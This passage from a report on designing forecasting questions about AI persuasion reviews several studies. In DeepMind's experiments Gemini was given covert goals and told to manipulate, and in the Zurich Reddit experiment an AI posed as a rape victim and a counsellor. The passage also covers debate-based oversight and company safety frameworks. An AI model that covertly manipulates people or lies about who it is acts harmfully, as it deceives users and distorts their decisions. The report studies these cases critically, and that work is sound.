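| Real deltas | Low in money, high in ethical problems | Low, since posters vary | Medium, by choosing which posts to answer | Strong for people who invite challenge |
| Human grades for replies | Medium | Fairly high with fixed posts and instructions | Easy, by training for the graders' taste | Weak |
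| Model judges and listeners | Very low | High while the same version is available | Very easy, by training against the model | Unproven |

Measuring people's opinions directly is a better test of a claim about changing minds, and cost is rarely a good reason to settle for one of the weaker proxies. Salvi and colleagues paid each participant $3.15, or about $2,800 for all 900. Their experiment was too small for some comparisons, but even one ten times as large would cost less than $30,000 in payments to participants.

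A debate question makes sense when the claim is about debating itself. An AI winning an established tournament with the usual judges would be a clear milestone, much like beating a chess champion, even if the win didn't predict anything about voters.

Debate questions are also useful when a judge's decision is the outcome that matters. Some AI safety researchers propose having two AIs argue for opposing answers to a hard question so that a less capable judge can pick the right one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong. A forecast about this method should resolve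 on how often judges choose correctly, because a very persuasive AI that argued for wrong answers would make the method worse.

Either kind of question should specify the format, the judges and how draws count, and it should require more than one debate. Two equally good debaters each have a 50% chance of winning a single debate, so one win is little evidence that the winner is better. If they meet 20 times with no draws, a given debater has only about a 2% chance of winning at least 15.

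## Measuring manipulation without harming participants

No responsible ethics board would approve an experiment in which a chatbot tries to talk participants into handing over their savings, injuring themselves or committing a crime. So however persuasive AI becomes, no ethical experiment can directly confirm that it can cause the outcomes people fear most from AI manipulation.

Forecasting questions that ignore this limit don't measure AI's ability to manipulate people. "Will a study show by 2028 that AI can talk people into ruinous payments?" will almost certainly resolve No, because researchers aren't allowed to run such a study. A forecaster who answers 1% is predicting how ethics boards will behave.

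Borrowing a legal definition of manipulation doesn't help much. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An experiment designed to keep harm small can't show that the harm was significant.

Medicine has a similar problem with challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) applies the rules for these trials to research that exposes people to conspiracy theories or bots. Those rules allow a trial only if no other method can answer the question, an independent board reviews the plan, and volunteers give informed consent and are free to leave. Doctors should also use the lowest dose that works. Persuasion researchers can use a low dose too, such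 as a false belief that they correct ten minutes later, but we can infer less from it about the effects of a high dose than we would like.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The 2026 study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the largest attempt so far to measure manipulation within these limits. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

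The finance experiments show how the design works. Participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform.

1. They divided an imaginary £1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one. The researchers had invented both funds.
2. Software randomly assigned about a third of them to read flip cards with analysts' opinions, slanted towards one fund. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving their money into one of the funds.
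3. For half of the people who talked with Gemini, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
4. Participants divided the £1,000 again. They could then ask to see a financial adviser about their own money, and could keep or invest an extra £1. They thought a replay of past markets would double, preserve or halve whatever they invested.
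5. A video and a text explained that the funds and the replay were fictitious, and a compulsory quiz checked that participants had understood.

In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a non-profit. The non-profits didn't exist, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up. In the health experiments, people chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. An ethics board inside DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised all nine experiments.

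The table shows what share of the people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards changed sides, and what share of participants committed money.

| Outcome | Flip cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
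| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, both versions of the AI clearly beat the cards on both outcomes. In policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards and got more petition signatures (39% and 40%, compared with 34%), but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the AI instructed to manipulate changed more minds than the cards, and neither version clearly raised spending.

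*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary, describes the AI as least effective on health. That is true relative to the cards, but without that comparison, the manipulative AI got more people to change sides on health (55%) than on policy (49%). The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which participants may have found more convincing than the summaries on the policy cards. People may also hold weaker views about a supplement they have just heard of than about school taxes. A question that compares topics therefore needs controls that are equally persuasive on each, which would be hard to arrange.

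None of these outcomes is a harm in itself. If the three market results were equally likely, an invested pound would be worth about £1.17 on average, so investing it may have been a good decision. The AI also argued for the stable fund in some conversations and the risky one in others. The experiments show that an AI with a covert goal can change what people choose, but not that it can get them to choose something bad for them.

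### Manipulative tactics and their success

To measure what the manipulative tactics added, it is better to compare the AI instructed to manipulate with the one that wasn't than to compare either with flip cards. Both versions of the AI could also persuade people with good arguments, so a comparison with flip cards doesn't isolate manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions on four outcomes in each of the three subjects, and found a clear difference in three of the twelve comparisons, all concerning beliefs or preferences. The instruction to manipulate made no clear difference to what people signed, requested or paid for.

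Gemini did respond to the instruction to manipulate. The researchers checked its replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency, and maligning an outside group. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue when the researchers told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. But the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be chance.

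Forecasts therefore need separate questions for efficacy (how far people change) and propensity (how often the AI uses manipulative techniques). On these data, the propensity question "Will a leading model use manipulative cues in at least 25% of replies when told to manipulate?" would have resolved Yes, while the efficacy question "Will telling a model to manipulate change significantly more minds on public policy?" would have resolved No.

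The results varied by cue. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned an outside group. These are correlations, so it could be that a model appeals to fear because the person is already resisting. The researchers also made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, and they revised the results after finding a data error. To learn whether appeals to fear work, they would need to assign them at random.

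Both versions of the AI hid their goal, and under some definitions that is manipulation even if every sentence is honest. The difference in results between the two versions would then leave out part of manipulation's effect. Adding a third version that stated its goal at the start would show how much hiding the goal contributed.

The cue rates depend on who labels the replies. The labels came from an AI judge, which matched expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples but people's labels only 57% of the time on a set of hard cases. In a small check on hard cases, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance, and they agreed with ordinary people no more often than chance. A question about cue rates should therefore name the judge and include its instructions, since a stricter judge could lower the measured rate from 30% to 20%.

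The question should also specify whether the rate is per reply or per conversation. If each reply independently had a 30.3% chance of containing a cue, 84% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. At 8.8%, the share would be 37%. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both shares, but a question with a 50% threshold could still easily resolve No if it counts replies and Yes if it counts conversations.

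### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In health and policy, for example, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on offer, but fewer strengthened their existing beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another.

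That's a sensible warning, but these comparisons can't show where the AI was most effective because they combine the people who talked with Gemini and the people who read cards. If Indians were more willing to donate in general, they would have donated more in every group, and the country difference would appear even if the AI had no effect anywhere. A question about whether manipulation works better in India than in the UK should compare the two countries' results after subtracting each country's control group result.

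### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

All of DeepMind's participants knew they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on r/ChangeMyView users who did not know they were being studied. The researchers posted AI-written replies on the forum, where users award a delta to a reply that changes their view.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three versions of the system. The first received only the post. The second also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had guessed from their posting history. The third was a model trained on replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

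| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's profile | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Forum users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because nobody randomly assigned posts to a human or an AI, and the human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who put in little effort. The researchers also analyzed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they answered, because they dropped those that were later deleted. The guessed profiles, among the most invasive parts of the experiment, made no clear difference.

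The AI also lied about who it was. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission, and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 42.9% of them. The forum's moderators reported in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that it had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the profiling AI also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

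The researchers said the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and gave the moderators an approval number. But in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed it. The moderators also say the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again.

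The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 and told the forum's users in April. The moderators said they would have refused permission, that people don't come to the forum "to be experimented upon", and that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, since users who suspect they are talking to bots may stop debating in good faith.

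The researchers' side has some merit. People in paid studies know that someone is watching, and the posters had asked for arguments against their views. The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and a person read every comment before it was posted. But US rules, as Sen and colleagues summarize them, allow a study without consent only if the risk is minimal, it doesn't harm people's rights, it would be impracticable otherwise, and participants learn the facts afterwards where appropriate. Those rules didn't bind a Swiss university, but they are a reasonable standard. Secretly profiling people and then inventing a rape to win an argument with them doesn't seem to meet the first two conditions.

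The researchers could also have asked for consent while keeping most of the study's realism. They could have recruited forum users who agreed that some replies over the next six months might come from an AI, without telling them which ones. These volunteers might have been more suspicious than other users, but they probably wouldn't have stayed that suspicious of every reply for six months.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and SWI swissinfo.ch reported concerns that profiling the users might have broken data protection law. The draft is no longer at its original public address, though copies exist. The released comments can't replace it because they don't show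 which version of the AI wrote each comment. The number of comments is also unclear, since The Decoder gives 1,783, about 250 more than the archive contains.

Suppose a question written in January 2025 had asked whether a field experiment would show, by the end of that year, AI earning deltas at at least twice the human rate. The draft reported three to six times the human rate, so the question would have resolved Yes if public drafts counted and No if it required a published paper. If the question hadn't said whether drafts counted, the resolver would have had to decide that.

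A rule that required only "ethics approval" wouldn't have excluded the experiment, since the draft reports approval. The question should have required that the approval cover the study as carried out, that the researchers follow the board's conditions and the platform's rules, and that the results still stand on the resolution date. That date could also have been set a few months after publication to give complaints time to surface.

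### Small stakes and invented products

Small real stakes are the nearest permitted substitute for serious losses. The donation experiment with canvassers and Claude supports the claim that AI can get people to part with small sums, but a forecaster can't assume the same holds for large ones. A person who gives away 17 pence of a bonus hardly needs to think about it, whereas someone about to transfer £20,000 may sleep on it, ask a relative or get a call from the bank. Each of these is a chance for the persuasion to fail that a ten-minute study doesn't include.

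The stakes in DeepMind's study were partly pretend, so it could test manipulation in choices about investments and supplements without anyone buying a bad one. But the results depend on participants having believed the stakes were real. A forecasting question that uses such a study should require a check, before the debriefing, of how many participants suspected that the charity or fund was fake.

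People also know nothing about an invented product except what the AI tells them, which probably makes their preferences easier to change than they would be for a familiar bank or medicine. But scammers promote unfamiliar investments too, so an invented fund may be a fairly realistic test for fraud.

Protecting participants can also limit what a study shows. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) gave participants hypothetical decisions to discuss with an AI, and excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Giving the AI a hidden objective was enough to shift people's choices for the worse, and adding psychological strategies made little further difference, much as DeepMind later found. Excluding vulnerable people was right, but manipulation may harm them most, so a small effect in such a study can't rule out a large one among people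 who are ill, lonely or desperate.

### Wrong answers and unspecified persuasion

Some researchers have an AI argue for a wrong answer, as in the 2025 quiz experiment with Claude, and tell people the truth afterwards. If accuracy earns a bonus, people who believe the AI miss out on a little money. A forecaster can infer that AI can mislead people about facts they don't know well. But people have no reason to resist a wrong answer about an optical illusion, so accepting one doesn't show that they would accept a lie about their own health. Because the researchers correct the false belief quickly, as in the conspiracy experiments, the result also doesn't show how long it would last.

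People can also consent to persuasion without knowing exactly what form it will take. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human experts, participants gave informed consent without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute approved the study.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as investing or feeling lonely. In some conversations the AI had a hidden incentive that would harm the user, such as making a lonely person more dependent on it. In others it had a benign incentive or none. Participants consented to the procedures but learned about the incentives only in a full debriefing. An ethics board approved the study, and the researchers added safeguards because it involved deception.

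Such studies can show how a hidden agenda affects people who have agreed to talk with an AI. People are probably less guarded at home, where they have no reason to wonder what a researcher is testing. Shen and colleagues also avoided extreme harms, and they say their data may understate manipulation when more is at stake.

The same design can test ways to protect people from manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), paid participants spent half an hour in a study with a manipulative AI, and some of them saw live warnings about its tactics and hidden incentives. A question about whether warnings reduce belief change could resolve on such an experiment, and the answer might be more useful than another measurement of the AI's power to change beliefs.

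### Simulated users

Researchers can test for much worse manipulation if an AI plays the victim, because no real user is exposed to it. The simulated user can be suicidal, bankrupt or fourteen years old, and researchers can run thousands of conversations overnight. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for covert psychological manipulation, uses automated conversations of this kind.

Testing a model with simulated participants is a reasonable way to find out whether it will attempt manipulation, but the rates don't carry over directly to people. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their policy conversations with simulated participants instead of people, the share of replies with manipulative cues roughly doubled.

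| Instructions to the AI | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Covert goal and told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The question "Will the model use manipulative cues in at least half of its replies when told to?" would resolve No with real participants and Yes with simulated ones. The researchers think the results differ because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation, which changes how the model responds.

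Simulations are much weaker evidence about whether manipulation succeeds. Shen and colleagues applied four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to their 1,035 conversations. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was clearly linked to how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was just 0.14. A polite conversation may change someone's mind more than one full of manipulative language.

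They also asked four models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, but the best model was still typically off by 20 points. Always guessing the average change would typically be off by about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. The models also had the person's real replies to work from, which a simulation has to invent.

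For now, a simulated suicide or bank transfer shows only how an AI playing the victim responded. A forecaster can treat it as a warning sign that the model being tested may push people toward such acts. It would count as evidence about people only if researchers first showed that the simulation predicts human results in milder cases they are allowed to test. Even then, applying it to severe cases would be a guess.

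### Observing real use

Researchers can study harm they did not cause without adding to it. Police reports, company logs and public posts can include cases of lost savings and crimes that no experiment would be allowed to cause. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the Zurich comments is a small example. It harmed nobody and described the tactics of an AI that had lied to real people, but it could not show which tactics worked.

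Observation can establish that a harm happened, and sometimes how often, but usually not how much of it the AI caused. If 200 people lose money after talking with a fraudulent chatbot, some of them would have lost it to a human scammer anyway. Lonely people may talk more with chatbots, so a link between heavy use and distress doesn't show whether the use caused the distress.

Researchers could partly get around this by randomizing protection. A bank might show a new warning about AI scams to half of its customers, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' losses after a year. Nobody would face more danger than before. If the warning worked, the difference would measure real losses from manipulation, though it would understate the total because no warning stops every scam. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from two victims per 1,000 customers to one, the trial would need about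 23,500 customers in each group, which is feasible for a large bank. The bank should stop the trial and warn everyone as soon as the benefit is clear.

### Rules for questions about manipulation

A question writer can't make a severe harm measurable, but can avoid rewarding it and can be honest about the gap.

- Require approval from a named type of ethics board before recruitment begins, and say whether a company's internal board counts. DeepMind's would fail a rule that required a board outside the company.
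- Don't assume that every persuasion study has approval. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports consent and a full debriefing but no board review, on the grounds that the study only used questionnaires.
- Require debriefing, with a correction of any false claim the AI made. A short quiz is a good way to check that people understood it.
- Exclude results from a study that broke its approved plan, even if they are accurate. Otherwise a researcher who ignores the rules can settle the question before one who follows them.
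- Never let a Yes depend on harm that a forecaster could cause or encourage. Traders on Manifold have already spent a month pressuring someone over how to resolve a market, and a payout that depended on a real victim would create a much worse temptation.
- Ask about tactics and success separately. If the claim is that manipulation works better than honest persuasion, compare a manipulative AI with an honest one.
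- State in the question itself how far the measure falls short of the outcome people fear.

The last rule takes only a sentence or two, as these examples show.

| Feared outcome | Permitted measure | What the question should admit |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks people out of their savings | Share of a £3 bonus given up | Nobody could lose more than £3, and the researchers supplied it |
| AI talks people into dangerous treatments | Choice between invented supplements | Nobody took anything, and people who were ill may have been excluded |
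| AI makes lonely people dependent on it | Belief that AI can give emotional support, after one chat | A change in belief is not dependence, which may take months |
| AI encourages self-harm or crime | Replies to a simulated user | The result shows what the model writes, not what a person would do |

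## Using company safety reports and official statistics

Experiments can't cover the worst kinds of manipulation, and even for mild kinds they are slow and expensive. Question writers therefore often rely on a document that someone else will publish anyway, such as an AI company's safety report or a government's fraud statistics. This costs forecasters nothing, and the resolver only has to look up a word or a number. But the publisher has no duty to forecasters, and can change its definitions or stop publishing while the question is open.

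### The OpenAI persuasion question

In December 2023, two months after Altman's post about superhuman persuasion, OpenAI (2023) adopted a Preparedness Framework for tracking catastrophic risks from its models. The framework committed the company to rating models Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion.

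A year later, these ratings looked like an excellent resolution source. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025 and asked whether OpenAI's persuasion rating, then Medium, would rise to High by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, reported a median forecast of 40%. Metaculus opened its own version, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), which specified the rating before safeguards. The Metaculus forecast was also 40% in January 2025, from eight people, and had risen to 52% by February, from 11 people.

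On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a new version of the framework without the persuasion category. The survey's organizers annulled the persuasion question, resolving it as "N/A (Category removed)". The questions about the other three areas all resolved Yes. Two of them asked about a rise from Low to Medium. The new version abolished those levels too, but OpenAI had already rated both areas Medium earlier that year.

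A strict resolver could reasonably have answered No instead of annulling the Metaculus question. Read literally, the question was whether OpenAI would report a High score by a certain date, and OpenAI didn't. With a No, a 40% forecast would have scored 0.16. Forecasters had some warning that the framework might change, because OpenAI had called it a "living document" from the start. But most of them were presumably trying to predict how persuasive the models would become, and a No would have rewarded low forecasts because OpenAI edited its framework. Annulment was probably fairer, since the question didn't mention removal.

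### What "High" meant

The table shows how the 2023 framework defined the four persuasion levels, and what each definition left open.

| Level | Standard | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Which article, and for which readers |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human content, such as an op-ed or a talk with a random person | Whether matching one of these is enough |
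| High | "Empirically comparable persuasive effectiveness to a country-wide change agent" | Who counts as a change agent, and how to measure their effect |
| Critical | Able to "convince almost anyone to take action" against their natural interest | What share is "almost anyone", and who decides what is in a person's interest |

The definition of High is the worst of these. A country-wide change agent could be a president, a protest leader or a television host. Such people owe much of their influence to their position and audience, but the definition is about the content a model can produce. A president's speech might persuade no better than an ordinary op-ed if readers didn't know who wrote it. Because the definition says "empirically", it also requires a measured human effect for comparison, which the framework didn't supply. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

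A clairvoyant therefore couldn't say whether the AI that beat canvassers in 2026 was High. The question was still easy to resolve, because it depended only on whether OpenAI had published the word "High". But the vague definition meant that people were forecasting a decision by OpenAI's staff rather than the abilities of a model.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, so a High rating before safeguards meant extra work or a delay. Some survey respondents expected this to make OpenAI reluctant to report increases in risk ratings. Epoch AI thinks they may have overestimated this motive, since OpenAI did report a rise to High for weapons of mass destruction, which the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance.

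### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet the criteria for a tracked risk and that many of its challenges needed solutions at the level of society. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

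OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. It was most likely severity, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and has no obvious dollar cost. OpenAI may also have thought that persuasion can be undone, since people can change their minds again. That is reasonable for an ordinary advertisement but less so for very strong persuasion, because people who are thoroughly convinced see no reason to reconsider.

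Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected criticism of the removal in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the removal a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings, objected that persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states than to others. An anonymous AI safety researcher defended OpenAI, arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than a chemical attack. The researcher had a point about the old definitions. But belief-shift experiments already existed, and data collection for the large UK study ended the following month, so difficulty of measurement is a weak reason for not testing at all.

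Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might deprioritize risks just as their systems got closer to posing them. There is no evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion because a High rating was near. But if companies do behave this way, annulment will mostly remove questions that were likely to resolve Yes.

Suppose 40 of 100 such questions would resolve Yes if companies always kept reporting, but companies stop reporting the category in 20 of those 40 cases and in only 6 of the 60 that would resolve No.

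| Treatment of dropped categories | Yes resolutions | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Companies never drop any | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Annul the question | 20 of 74 | 27% |
| Resolve the question No | 20 of 100 | 20% |

A forecaster who correctly thinks a model has a 40% chance of reaching the level should therefore answer 27% under the annulment rule. Anyone who reads the 27% as an estimate of AI's abilities will be misled, and nothing in the question's text would alert them to the problem.

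### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might raise the risk of severe harm. To reach the manipulation level, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that DeepMind has identified, and it must be reasonable to expect extra harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, has the same definition.

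This improves on "country-wide change agent" because it refers to changes in people, which researchers can measure. It still has no number for "substantially", and the expected harm is a matter of judgment. DeepMind calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change a lot. Version 3.1 also introduced lower levels for significant but not severe risks. DeepMind set them for weapons of mass destruction and for models that can evade oversight, but not for manipulation, so no official level covers a moderately manipulative model.

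DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to give early warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. A model that crosses one gets further study and possibly more safeguards. But if DeepMind decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, it may move the threshold instead. A question that resolves on an alert threshold should therefore specify the date of the version it uses.

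Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached. Between the two evaluations, DeepMind revised its method to focus on expected harm in the real world. A question on whether the next leading Gemini model would reach the threshold could therefore have resolved No because the test had changed.

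To test manipulation, DeepMind ran a smaller version of its flip-card experiments with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro, instructed to persuade and supplied with manipulative techniques, beat the cards on most measures. It used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly better at influencing people, and its results did not come near the alert threshold. The comparison between models is weak evidence that progress had stopped. Even with 421 people talking to each model, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who change their minds, and a much smaller chance of detecting a rise to 55%.

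A question could use the largest odds ratio for belief change reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). It was 3.6 compared with people who had no AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. If 35% of people changed their minds without the AI, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean 66% did with it. But the card doesn't give the threshold's value, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to it. A maximum also tends to rise when researchers measure more outcomes, even if the model stays the same.

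In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any of the framework's levels. The statement appears in a model card for audio models that translate and transcribe speech, but DeepMind relied on tests of its two most capable general models. Forecasters interested in voice persuasion may therefore find that a report on an audio model includes no test of it.

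Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. These pages include an assessment against the critical level and a section on independent outside testing. Because the report covers so much, a question has to specify whether it resolves on the critical level, the alert threshold or a particular measured effect.

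Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, seven to nine months apart. At that rate, the framework will be revised at least once while a year-long question is open. Forecasters may have to check for new versions themselves, since the latest came out without a press release, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

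### Other developers' reports

The same heading in another company's report can refer to a different test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) measures harmful manipulation with MakeMeSay, a game between two AI models. One model has to get the other to say a codeword within 15 turns. It can't say the codeword itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small, older model, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did badly even on a very simple test.

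Grok 4.20's result in the game doesn't show that it is poor at persuading people. No humans took part, and getting a chatbot to say "lantern" takes a different skill from changing a person's view of the pension age. Grok 4.20 was one of the models that, as a group, out-persuaded debaters and canvassers in the 2026 experiments. The published lead is an average across several models, so it doesn't show how Grok did alone, but it is a stronger reason for concern than the game is for reassurance. A question that resolves Yes when "any leading developer reports a high manipulation capability" would treat the game and the experiments with people as equivalent.

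A report can also come late or never. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report it had promised governments. Google later published a short one and then said, according to Fortune, that it would issue fuller reports only once per model family. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. A question about "the next model's safety report" therefore needs a rule for how it resolves if that model doesn't get one.

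### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. A regulator's published decision under this ban would be a clear resolution source that companies can't rewrite. But whether regulators issue one depends on complaints, priorities and legal resources as well as on what AI can do, so several years without a decision would be weak evidence about AI's abilities.

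The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to measuring capability. During drafting, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy that testing for disinformation and damage to democracy had become voluntary. In the final version, from July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks, which are harmful manipulation, cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. One developer's framework covers the same four, according to a version comparison by METR (2025), an AI evaluation group.

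The code makes it less likely that a signatory will drop the subject, as OpenAI did. Each company defines the risk it will accept, so there is no common threshold. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office but have to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. A forecasting question should rely on the public summary and include a rule for how it resolves if there isn't one.

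### Fraud, influence operations and elections

Official figures on AI-assisted fraud measure real losses, which experiments can't. But the total is a product of several things, and persuasive skill affects only some of them:

reported AI losses = attempts × success rate × average loss × share reported × share labelled as AI

The table uses invented numbers for two consecutive years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
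|---|---|---|
| Attempts using AI | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 0.8% |
| Average loss | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Share of losses reported | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those labelled as AI | 10% | 30% |
| Reported AI losses | £200,000 | £1,440,000 |

Reported losses rise more than sevenfold even though each attempt has become less likely to succeed. Much of the rise comes from labelling cases as AI-related, which is especially unreliable because victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote to them. If the police add an AI checkbox to their form, reported losses can jump without any change in crime.

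Official fraud statistics are hard to interpret as evidence about persuasion. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, 25% more than in 2023. The number of reports hardly changed, but the share of people filing them who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Scams may have become more convincing, with or without AI, or people who lost nothing may have stopped reporting them. A forecast question about total reported losses can be resolved, but because scammers don't disclose how many attempts they make, the answer wouldn't show whether a larger share of attempts had succeeded.

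Reports of influence operations, in which governments or companies secretly try to sway public opinion, include only the operations that investigators detect. OpenAI, for example, publishes cases in which it caught people using its models for this purpose. The number of cases depends on how many investigators the company employs and how careless the operators are, and the best operations may never appear. In its first such report, in May 2024, OpenAI described five operations and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale. That scale measures how far an operation spreads, so an unpersuasive message with a large audience can outrank a persuasive one that few people see. A question about detected misuse can use these counts if it defines what counts as one operation. Otherwise, a company can raise its total by reporting two branches of a campaign separately.

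Election results are the most reliable of these figures because they always appear and have fixed definitions. They are also the least informative about AI because they don't show how people would have voted without it, and no future event will reveal that. If a candidate who used chatbots wins by one point, the chatbots may have made the difference, but so may other factors, such as the weather.

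A question could instead resolve on an official finding. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, partly because of undisclosed use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign. A question about whether a court would find that AI had been used improperly in an election could have resolved Yes on this ruling. But the court judged how the campaign was run and did not measure how many votes AI changed.

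### A fallback clause for the OpenAI question

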